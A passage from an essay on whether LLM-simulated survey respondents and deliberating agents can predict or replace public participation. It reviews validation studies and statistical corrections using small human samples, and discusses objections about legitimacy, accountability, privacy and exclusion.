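To test predictions about individuals, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with a lookup table built from real survey answers and with some statistical models. On American social attitudes, the language models at best tied with the table. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Neither partial credit for near misses nor larger models closed the gap.

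An authority with a new question can't use a lookup table, which requires earlier answers to the same question, but it may have answers to related questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested programs that predict an answer from how similar the wording of two questions is. Language models generally did better, but on one of two surveys about automated vehicles the programs matched them when 20% of the responses were known. Some of a model's accuracy may therefore come from similarities in wording rather than from an understanding of the people surveyed.

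The comparison with the no-change forecast needs several events, including some where the overall balance of opinion moved more than it did in the Korean reactor poll, where it hardly changed. A simulation that always predicted a ten-point rise would seem accurate if it were tested only on an event where opinion rose by ten points.

Subtracting the change found by re-asking can alter how realistic a simulation looks. Suppose agents' support for a rent cap rises from 50% to 62% after a discussion, but from 50% to 58% when the same agents answer again without a discussion. The discussion accounts for only 4 of the 12 points. The comparable human figure is the change among participants minus the change in a control group. If support rose from 50% to 57% among participants and from 50% to 51% in the control group, the human effect was 6 points. The simulated effect of 4 points is fairly close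 to that, but the raw changes of 12 and 7 points would make it look much too large.

People don't answer consistently either, which limits how closely a simulation can be expected to match them. *Plausible but Not Valid* scored 37 models on how well they reproduced the statistical properties of real survey data, such as the spread of answers and the correlations between them. The best language model scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. The best language model was therefore not far below the human score, but it did no better than the cheaper statistical model.

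### Testing on data the model cannot have seen

A model can match an old survey by reproducing its memorized results, so accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, as Hullman and colleagues explain. Changing the names in an old case, as Jang and colleagues did with the Korean reactors, partly addresses this problem. It is better to make the predictions before collecting the human answers.

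Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested simulated respondents against an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, from that person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions and their planned analysis on July 8, 2026, before the survey began, and 1,161 residents later took the survey.

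The simulation ranked the questions by average answer rather well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines made from the 2025 answers. It was even better at predicting which questions would divide city and county residents, and in which direction (0.88). This is good evidence that simulated respondents can do more than repeat published results, at least when the builder knows a lot about each person.

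Individual predictions were less reliable. The typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, and only 37.5% had. It also predicted that residents walked a few times a week, but they reported walking a few times a month. The simulated answers varied too little, and its ranking of questions by how much people disagreed was not clearly better than chance (0.31). That last failure matters because anyone choosing a topic for a deliberation would want to know which questions divide people.

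Bafna and colleagues also estimated how well any prediction could have done by repeatedly splitting the human respondents into two random halves and comparing the halves' rankings. The halves agreed almost perfectly on average answers (0.98), so the model had room to improve. They agreed much less on differences between conservatives and liberals (0.35), because the two groups hardly differed on windows, walking and local shops. The model's score of 0.08 on these differences was poor, though no prediction could have scored high.

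An organiser could do the same for a minipublic by registering the agents' predicted final survey results before the first meeting, alongside the no-change forecast. Anthis and colleagues recommend adding forecasts by human experts, which would show whether the simulation predicts anything that experienced facilitators miss.

Hullman and colleagues describe another option for researchers who can list in advance every case they care about. Suppose someone studying online discussion combines three recruitment rules, four numbers of rounds and five topics, making 60 versions. They simulate all 60 and run a random 15 with people. The average error in those 15 is a fair estimate of the average error in all 60, even if the model has memorised material about some of the topics, but not necessarily of the error on a sixth topic.

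### Reporting across models and prompts

Changing the model can reverse a simulated majority, so a result from one model and one prompt could be due to the choice of model and prompt. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 across the 37 models. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), studies of synthetic respondents usually report only one version of each model.

A careful user would fix a set of models and prompts in advance and report the results for every combination. Reporting only the best-fitting combination is misleading because it may match the human data by luck. With six models and five prompts, for example, there are 30 chances for this to happen. Anyone who wants to use only the best combination should select it on one part of the human data and measure its accuracy on another.

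A wide range of results across models is a clear warning, but a narrow range is only mildly reassuring because models share many errors that averaging their answers won't remove.

### Correcting an estimate with a small sample

A simulation that passes these tests may still have errors that affect the conclusion. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what is being studied, for example when a model is wrong about tenants more often than about homeowners.

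Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, uses a small human sample to measure the model's error and subtract it. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to research on human behaviour. It treats people's answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

Suppose a city asks 1,000 personas about a rent cap and 70% support it. It also asks a random sample of 100 residents, and 55% support it. The simulation's builder then makes a persona for each of those residents from the same kind of information as the other personas, without revealing the resident's answer. Of these matched personas, 68% support the cap. The model therefore overestimates support among these residents by 13 points, and subtracting 13 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of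 57%.

The same sum can be written another way:

corrected estimate = 55 + (70 − 68) = 57

In this form, the personas serve only to show that the 100 residents are probably a little less favourable than the city as a whole. The correction works even if the model greatly overstates support, as long as it does so equally in both sets of personas.

The estimate is right on average, but it isn't necessarily more precise than the 55%. If y is a resident's answer, f is the matched persona's answer, n is the number of residents and N is the number of other personas, the variance is

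Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

The first term is random error from using a limited number of personas, and a builder can make it as small as they like by adding more. The second depends on how closely the personas track individual residents, and more personas don't reduce it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, expand it as

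Var(y − f) = Var(y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(y, f)

The 100 residents alone have a variance of Var(y)/n. With a very large pool of personas, the correction therefore improves on them only if Cov(y, f) is more than half of Var(f). In terms of the correlation between y and f, this means

correlation > ½ × (standard deviation of f / standard deviation of y)

For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share answering yes. In this example, it is 0.498 for the residents and 0.466 for their matched personas, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.47. A persona would have to give the same answer as its resident about 74% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. With only 1,000 personas in the pool, the correlation has to exceed about 0.52.

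The digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* have an average correlation of about 0.2, which falls well short of this. At that level, combining 100 residents with unlimited personas would give an estimate about as precise as one from 66 residents alone.

### Weighting the model's answers

The remedy is to multiply the personas' contribution by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = 55 + λ(70 − 68)

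At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the model, and at λ = 1 it is the original correction. The variance becomes

λ² Var(f) / N + Var(y − λf) / n

and with a very large pool the best weight is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), limited to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows what this does to the example.

| Correlation | Unweighted correction is worth | Best weight | Weighted correction is worth | Weighted estimate |
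|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 residents | 0 | 100 residents | 55.0% |
| 0.2 | 66 | 0.21 | 104 | 55.4% |
| 0.47 | 100 | 0.50 | 128 | 56.0% |
| 0.7 | 177 | 0.75 | 196 | 56.5% |

The table assumes that the builder knows the best weight. In practice they have to estimate it from the same 100 residents, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this adds error. For normally distributed answers, the weighted correction improves on the human answers alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 people and 0.24 for 20. Using one half of the sample to set the weight and the other half to make the estimate, then swapping them, avoids error margins that are too narrow but raises the threshold for 100 people to about 0.14. For yes-or-no questions, these figures are only a rough guide. With 100 people, the correction increases the variance by only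 about 1% or 2% when the model's answers are pure noise.

The gains in real surveys have been small too. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method with 100 people on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the four ways of simulating answers missed the true average by between 35% and 86% across the three questions. The weighted correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. Much of that improvement came from having asked 100 people, since the weights given to the simulated answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. The unweighted correction made the estimates only as precise as a survey of 57 to 68 people, while the weighted correction made them as precise as a survey of 101 to 107, with a best result of 114 on the diet question. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models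 as study participants*, puts the gains in existing demonstrations at up to about 15%, and notes that people's answers are too noisy for any model to predict very well.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. A model can get the average right and still be useless for this purpose if it gives the same answer for everybody, because its answers then don't show which people are more favourable than others.

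Using the language model to decide how many people should answer each question reduced error further. The rule assigns respondents in proportion to the square root of the variance left after the correction, so a question with four times as much variance gets twice as many people. With equal numbers for every question, the weighted correction reduced squared error by 3.6% in one survey and 1.5% in the other. Redistributing the respondents raised these reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. But the method predicts the remaining variance from earlier surveys with both human and simulated answers, which few organisers of a first consultation will have.

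People whose answers were used to fine-tune a model can't also be used to correct it, because the model will look more accurate on them than it is. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two tasks, the error was smallest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction.

### What still needs people who have deliberated

Correcting an overall result doesn't correct the result for every group within it. In the diet survey, a single correction reduced the error for six of seven groups, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A city that wants an accurate figure for tenants needs enough tenants in its human sample to correct that figure separately.

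The method also doesn't change anything an agent wrote. The corrected figure is 57%, but the personas and transcript are the same as before, so the transcript may still contain invented objections or omit real ones. The method doesn't help someone who wants to find arguments or represent a particular person.

The human sample also has to come from the population being estimated, as Mani and colleagues explicitly assume. If the 100 residents are volunteers with strong feelings about rents, the correction will pull the result towards their opinions. And if they answered a survey at home, their answers can correct an estimate of what the city's residents think now, but not of what they would think after discussing the question. The personas could be 13 points too high before a discussion and 5 points too low after it, because the agents' opinions drift for different reasons than people's do.

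To correct the second estimate, the city would have to bring the 100 residents together, give them information, let them talk and then survey them. It would also need matched agents that had gone through a simulated version of the same event. The variance formula would still understate the uncertainty, because it assumes the residents are independent, and people at one table influence each other. If they sat in ten groups of ten and 5% of the variation in their final answers lay between groups, the 100 residents would give about as much precision as 69 independent ones. The city would then have held a deliberative poll, and the agents could at best make its result somewhat more precise.

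## Whether simulation may replace participation

If better models and more human data made a city's simulation always match the conclusion its residents would have reached in a deliberative poll, some objections to replacing people with agents would disappear, but others would be just as strong.

The best argument for replacing participation with simulation comes from how people defend minipublics. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* describes a large, randomly selected assembly as a "good simulation" of what millions of people would think if they could deliberate. In Ireland's 2018 referendum, two thirds of voters supported legalising abortion, close to the share of the citizens' assembly that had recommended it. In France, pollsters tested 14 major proposals from a citizens' convention on climate and found majority support for all but one. If an assembly is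 valuable because it predicts the public's considered opinion, a cheaper method that predicts it equally well should be just as valuable.

Landemore thinks a law's legitimacy depends on the exchange of reasons, so knowing people's opinions isn't enough. An AI that read and combined everybody's political views would provide a very detailed snapshot of opinion, which might be a good starting point for deliberation but couldn't replace it. A perfect simulation is harder to classify because it would predict what citizens would think after exchanging reasons, although none of them had exchanged any. Landemore's introduction tentatively suggests that the benefits of simulating mass deliberation may outweigh the concerns about legitimacy, up to a point.

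### Deferring to a result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) gives the fullest account of what would still be missing if simulation replaced participation, though it concerns rule by experts and minipublics rather than AI. Lafont objects to any shortcut that expects citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions. A citizen defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with time and information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, and so does one who trusts a panel only because it is competent, since a competent panel can still decide against her values. A voter who knows nothing about an issue does not defer blindly if she picks a representative who shares her aims.

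By this definition, relying on an agent that speaks for one person would not be blind if the agent reliably reached the view that person would have reached. But a simulated assembly might correctly predict that 60% of residents would support a rent cap, and a particular resident still could not learn from that prediction whether she would be one of them.

Lafont argues that citizens have no more reason to think that a minipublic's majority shares their values than that its minority does. That seems too strong, because a resident who knew nothing about how she differed from her neighbours should put her chance of being in the majority at 60%. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020), Lafont's critic Goodin argues similarly that someone who defers to majorities because this most often gets them their way isn't deferring blindly, and Lafont accepts this. But people in a group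 that usually loses votes have good reason to expect to be in the minority, and a more accurate simulation would only confirm it.

Lafont also argues that people can't make a decision their own blindly, even though they can obey it that way. Suppose an assembly approves editing the genes of human embryos. It may have judged that gene editing is harmless in general, or that the benefits outweigh the risks, and each reason commits a person to different conclusions about other issues. Citizens have to work out for themselves how the decision fits with what they already believe. A simulation could supply a transcript of reasons, but a citizen who weighed them would be doing her own deliberating. Lafont doesn't object to that, and welcomes minipublics that give voters information and arguments before a referendum.

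Laws bind the people who voted against them, so a majority owes those people a justification that addresses their actual views, however mistaken these seem. Of the arguments against replacing participation with simulation, this is the hardest to answer. Lafont gives the example of a mother who wants her son to stop texting while driving. She may be certain that he is wrong, but if she answers his objections, he may come to accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. She also risks being persuaded by him. If one agent raises the son's objection and another answers it, the mother hasn't answered him and he can't persuade her, however accurate the simulation is.

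Goodin replies that complete agreement is unattainable, and that people have many reasonable ways to use others' judgment without deferring blindly. Lafont responds that the argument only rules out the extreme case, so the two disagree less than it first appears. An official or voter who reads a simulated discussion critically, along with other evidence, is not deferring blindly. A published headline figure is more of a problem. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of a referendum vote but wins 80% because people with no view of their own follow a minipublic. Opponents then get a misleading picture of how many people the proposal has convinced. A simulated majority could have the same effect even if the prediction behind it was correct.

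### What people gain by taking part

A simulation without human participants can't teach anyone about the issue or give them practice in discussing it. The two scholars of deliberation who proposed simulated discussions on GPT-4o acknowledge this loss and cite research in which deliberation increased people's knowledge, trust in politics, concern for the public good and sense that they can understand and influence politics (internal efficacy). They also cite a review of 100 studies by Theuwis, Van Ham and Jacobs (2024), which found consistent shifts towards more democratic attitudes. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide and says they seem to reduce polarisation and reconnect people to political life.

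These benefits are a strong reason to hold more minipublics, but they count for less when a city is deciding whether to cancel a particular one, because a citizens' jury is small and few residents would lose anything directly if it were cancelled. The loss would be larger if other people also gained from following the jury's work. The two scholars mention evidence of such effects and speculate that watching a simulated deliberation might produce them too, but offer no evidence for that.

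They are more hopeful about discussions in which people talk with agents. Serving on a jury can make people more active citizens, but jury trials have become rarer. A simulated jury with only some of the benefits would be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise never serve. Research on older chatbots gives some reason for doubt, because people told them less about themselves than they told other people, swore more and made less effort to clear up misunderstandings. Today's agents are far better at conversation, so this needs testing again. The test would have to measure what the human participants learned and how their attitudes changed, because the accuracy of the agents' opinions doesn't show either.

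### Authorisation and accountability

Low and colleagues object that the people a simulation represents usually can't see what it does, impose any sanction on it or correct it, even though the result may affect their lives. Their own platform, Habermolt, lets users inspect and change what their agents submit.

This is an improvement, but it depends on people having time to check. Users may be unaware of most of the deliberations their agents join, and reviewing 100 of them for five minutes each would take more than eight hours. The platform saves people time by letting them skip this checking, but the checking is what gives them control. Lafont argues that citizens who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can withdraw the authorisation later. An agent has far less power than a dictator, but agreeing to let it speak is likewise different from having a say in what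 it says.

Members of a minipublic aren't fully accountable either. Nobody elects them, and in another set of replies to critics, Lafont worries that minipublics with decision-making power lack accountability. But a journalist or neighbour can ask a member why they voted as they did, and the member can defend the vote or admit to second thoughts. An agent can also generate an explanation, but it has no reputation to lose and doesn't have to live with the policy.

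Someone else therefore has to answer for a simulation, most obviously the official who commissioned it. That official should not be able to defend a decision by saying the simulated public wanted it. Public bodies are probably not ready for this responsibility. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. More accurate simulations would make fewer errors, but they would not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain.

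### A reason not to invite people

The political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which gives participants little influence. A simulation can reproduce both. The builder may create no persona for a group, or create one that misstates the group's views or that the other agents ignore. Models tend to represent some minorities poorly when simulating survey responses. More accurate personas would reduce these problems.

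Organisers may still be tempted to simulate people instead of inviting them. In 2023, the organisers of a European citizens' panel on studying and training abroad used an image generator to make faces for personas of the people the policy was for. The pictures were meant to help participants empathise with them. Two critics of such methods, one of whom observed the panel, report that several of the personas were women of colour, a group mostly absent from the panels themselves. The case shows how easily an event can display diversity that its membership lacks, though it doesn't show that the personas caused the absence.

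Personas are also much easier for organisers to deal with than participants. They don't need childcare or interpreters, and they rarely object that the organisers are asking the wrong question. A real participant can object, tell others how the meeting went and organise opposition to the result. If a persona made the same objection word for word, the group it simulates would still have no member there to follow it up. More accurate personas might make matters worse, because organisers could more plausibly claim that the group had already had its say.

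The two scholars reply that limits on recruitment are real, and that some perspectives might not come up at all without a persona. They add the condition that personas must never replace efforts to recruit marginalised people. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because an organiser can always say that recruitment was too difficult. An authority could make compliance easier to check by publishing whom it tried to recruit, what it offered them and why they declined. Comparing its records from before and after it adopted simulation would also show whether it had started making less effort.

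### Privacy and disclosure

The two scholars consider privacy the concern with the greatest potential to harm individuals, and say it is difficult to manage with present systems. Models sometimes repeat personal information from their training data, so an invented persona could contain details about a real person. Attackers can also write prompts designed to extract private information. People who join a discussion with agents often tell personal stories, which the company that runs the model may use to train later versions. The scholars recommend models that don't train on users' prompts or answers, but think a full solution probably requires stronger regulation.

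Privacy can conflict with accuracy. The most accurate agents for individuals used two-hour interviews about people's lives, which reveal much more than basic demographic data. A person who wants to be represented faithfully therefore has to disclose more, and a leak would do more damage. People with the most to fear from disclosure, such as undocumented migrants, might reasonably refuse, which would leave their agents less accurate or their views missing.

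The scholars also want anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the software, the training data, the prompts, the number of runs and how the results will affect the decision. The number of runs matters because an official could run twenty simulations, publish only the most favourable one, and mislead readers even while describing its prompts and model truthfully. Full disclosure is impossible with most commercial models, because their developers don't reveal all their training data. Disclosure doesn't make a simulation legitimate by itself, but people outside the authority need it to challenge the result.

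### When nobody would otherwise deliberate

Most public decisions are made without a minipublic, such as a citizens' assembly, so comparing a simulation with a well-run assembly can be unfair. A small town may have only a few officials, no money for a citizens' jury and a week to decide. If a simulated discussion helps the officials notice a problem they had missed, the town is better off.

Accuracy matters a lot to this argument, because a misleading simulation could be worse than none. The officials could also cheaply telephone thirty residents or ask a tenants' group to comment on a draft, and a simulation should have to improve on those options. Even if it did, the town could only claim to have considered more arguments, since it would not have consulted its residents.

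The two scholars want simulation to complement human judgment, and they call a simulation that fully replaces human deliberation an anti-democratic shortcut, a term they take from Lafont. But it matters whose judgment the simulation complements. If a town replaces an advisory citizens' jury with agents, an official still makes the decision, but the official's judgment may be the only human judgment left in the process. The scholars' proposal for emergencies is easier to defend because communities respond to the simulated draft before the official acts.

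The argument also assumes that without a simulation there would be no deliberation. That may be true of the town this year, but it could be false in five years if the council has by then decided that cheap simulations mean it never needs to budget for a jury. Testing the agents can't show whether this will happen, because it depends on how institutions behave.

### Tools and epistemic agents

Flechtner distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable uses by whether people treat a model as a tool or as an epistemic agent. People treat it as a tool when its output supports their reasoning and they keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. They treat it as an epistemic agent when they accept it as a participant whose contributions carry weight of their own, as already reasoned positions. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the model is.

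Flechtner accepts models as tools for summarising information, translating, handling logistics, flagging breaches of the discussion rules and prompting people to consider points they may have overlooked. Flechtner does not accept simulated citizens, digital representatives or personas that speak for missing groups, because these are supposed to reason as the people they portray would. Flechtner argues that using current models in this way isn't justified, and that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind".

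However, the evidence for that last claim is mostly about fidelity. It consists largely of low diversity and small gains in the Deliberative Reason Index, both of which future models could improve. Flechtner acknowledges that different training or a combination of people and AI might change the conclusion. Higher fidelity could therefore settle much of this dispute, but would not answer Lafont's point that citizens owe one another reasons.

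Using agents as a tool to surface arguments can mislead a group if the arguments are presented as the words of invented people. Suppose a facilitator gives a group a list of ten possible objections to a rent cap, and the members discuss the ones they find convincing. This is close to Flechtner's reflection prompts. One item reads "As a landlady with two flats, I would have to sell". If a model invented her, she makes the concern more persuasive but is no evidence for it, like Tony, the invented business owner at the student assembly. The facilitator should write only that some landlords might sell and, if it matters to the decision, ask some landlords.

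Reporting how many agents raised a concern can also mislead readers. People can assess for themselves whether a cap might reduce repairs, but a statement such as "seven of ten agents feared fewer repairs" encourages them to treat the agents' agreement as evidence about the public, which it may not be.

Flechtner's practical test is whether users want to argue with the model or convince it, rather than just use its output. The test identifies a student who tries to win over a simulated business owner, but it doesn't always match the definition. A trainee facilitator has to treat agents as conversation partners, yet nobody needs to give the agents' opinions any weight. An official may never talk to an agent and still treat a simulated report as the considered view of the public. A better test is to ask what someone would do differently because the agents reached a conclusion, setting aside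 the reasons they gave for it.

Even a plain list of the model's objections can do harm, because ten items may look complete and discourage people from looking for what is missing. Better accuracy would help if it meant covering more of the concerns real people have. It would also help to ask participants for their own objections before showing them the model's.

### Scaling deliberation and the critics of technological fixes

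Some critics object to seeking a technical solution at all. The two who reported on the European panels argue that enthusiasts treat the problems of minipublics as matters of scale, speed and cost because technology can address those. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, participants received headsets and made avatars for an online session, but the session took place almost entirely by video call. The equipment mainly created obstacles for older and less technically confident people.

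The critics' larger complaint is that minipublics already separate individuals from the parties, unions and movements through which people gain power, and that AI separates them further. They describe the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator whose participants respond to its drafts and never to one another, as deliberation without citizens. They also object to giving large technology companies a central role. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that the focus on deliberation and random selection leads researchers to the wrong questions about AI, and that they should study lasting publics and how these shape collective behaviour. More accurate agents would not answer either criticism, and both also apply to minipublics made up entirely of people.

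Defenders of AI respond that democracy has a problem of scale. Bakker, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could ease the trade-offs between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. In a later version of the working paper *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers the title's question with "a qualified yes". Good deliberation becomes impossible beyond a few dozen or a few hundred people, so most citizens have no part in the discussions that shape the law.

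Landemore's main example is France's Great National Debate of 2019, the government's response to the Yellow Vest protests. It included about 10,000 local meetings and 1.9 million contributions to a website, and Landemore estimates that around 1.5% of the population took part. Retired people, men and supporters of President Macron were overrepresented at the meetings, while the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests were largely absent. People couldn't reply to one another on the website, so much of the participation wasn't deliberation.

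Landemore would improve on this with thousands of assemblies of randomly selected people who rotate between groups. She suggests that involving 10% to 15% of the population might be enough to count as mass deliberation. AI would moderate, translate, check facts, group similar arguments and detect when the discussions had stopped producing new ideas. It could also pass promising ideas between assemblies. Landemore warns that it might spread hostility towards minorities in the same way, and suggests oversight by an ethics committee.

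In this plan, AI supports deliberation among people, so defending it doesn't require defending simulated citizens. But simulation remains tempting because involving so many people is expensive. A citizens' jury costs roughly €2,000 a member on average, so involving 10% of the French population, about 6.7 million people, just once would cost about €13 billion. Automated moderation and translation could reduce that considerably, but people would still have to give up their time. The critics could still object that millions of people had talked in small groups without forming an organisation strong enough to make the government act on their recommendations.
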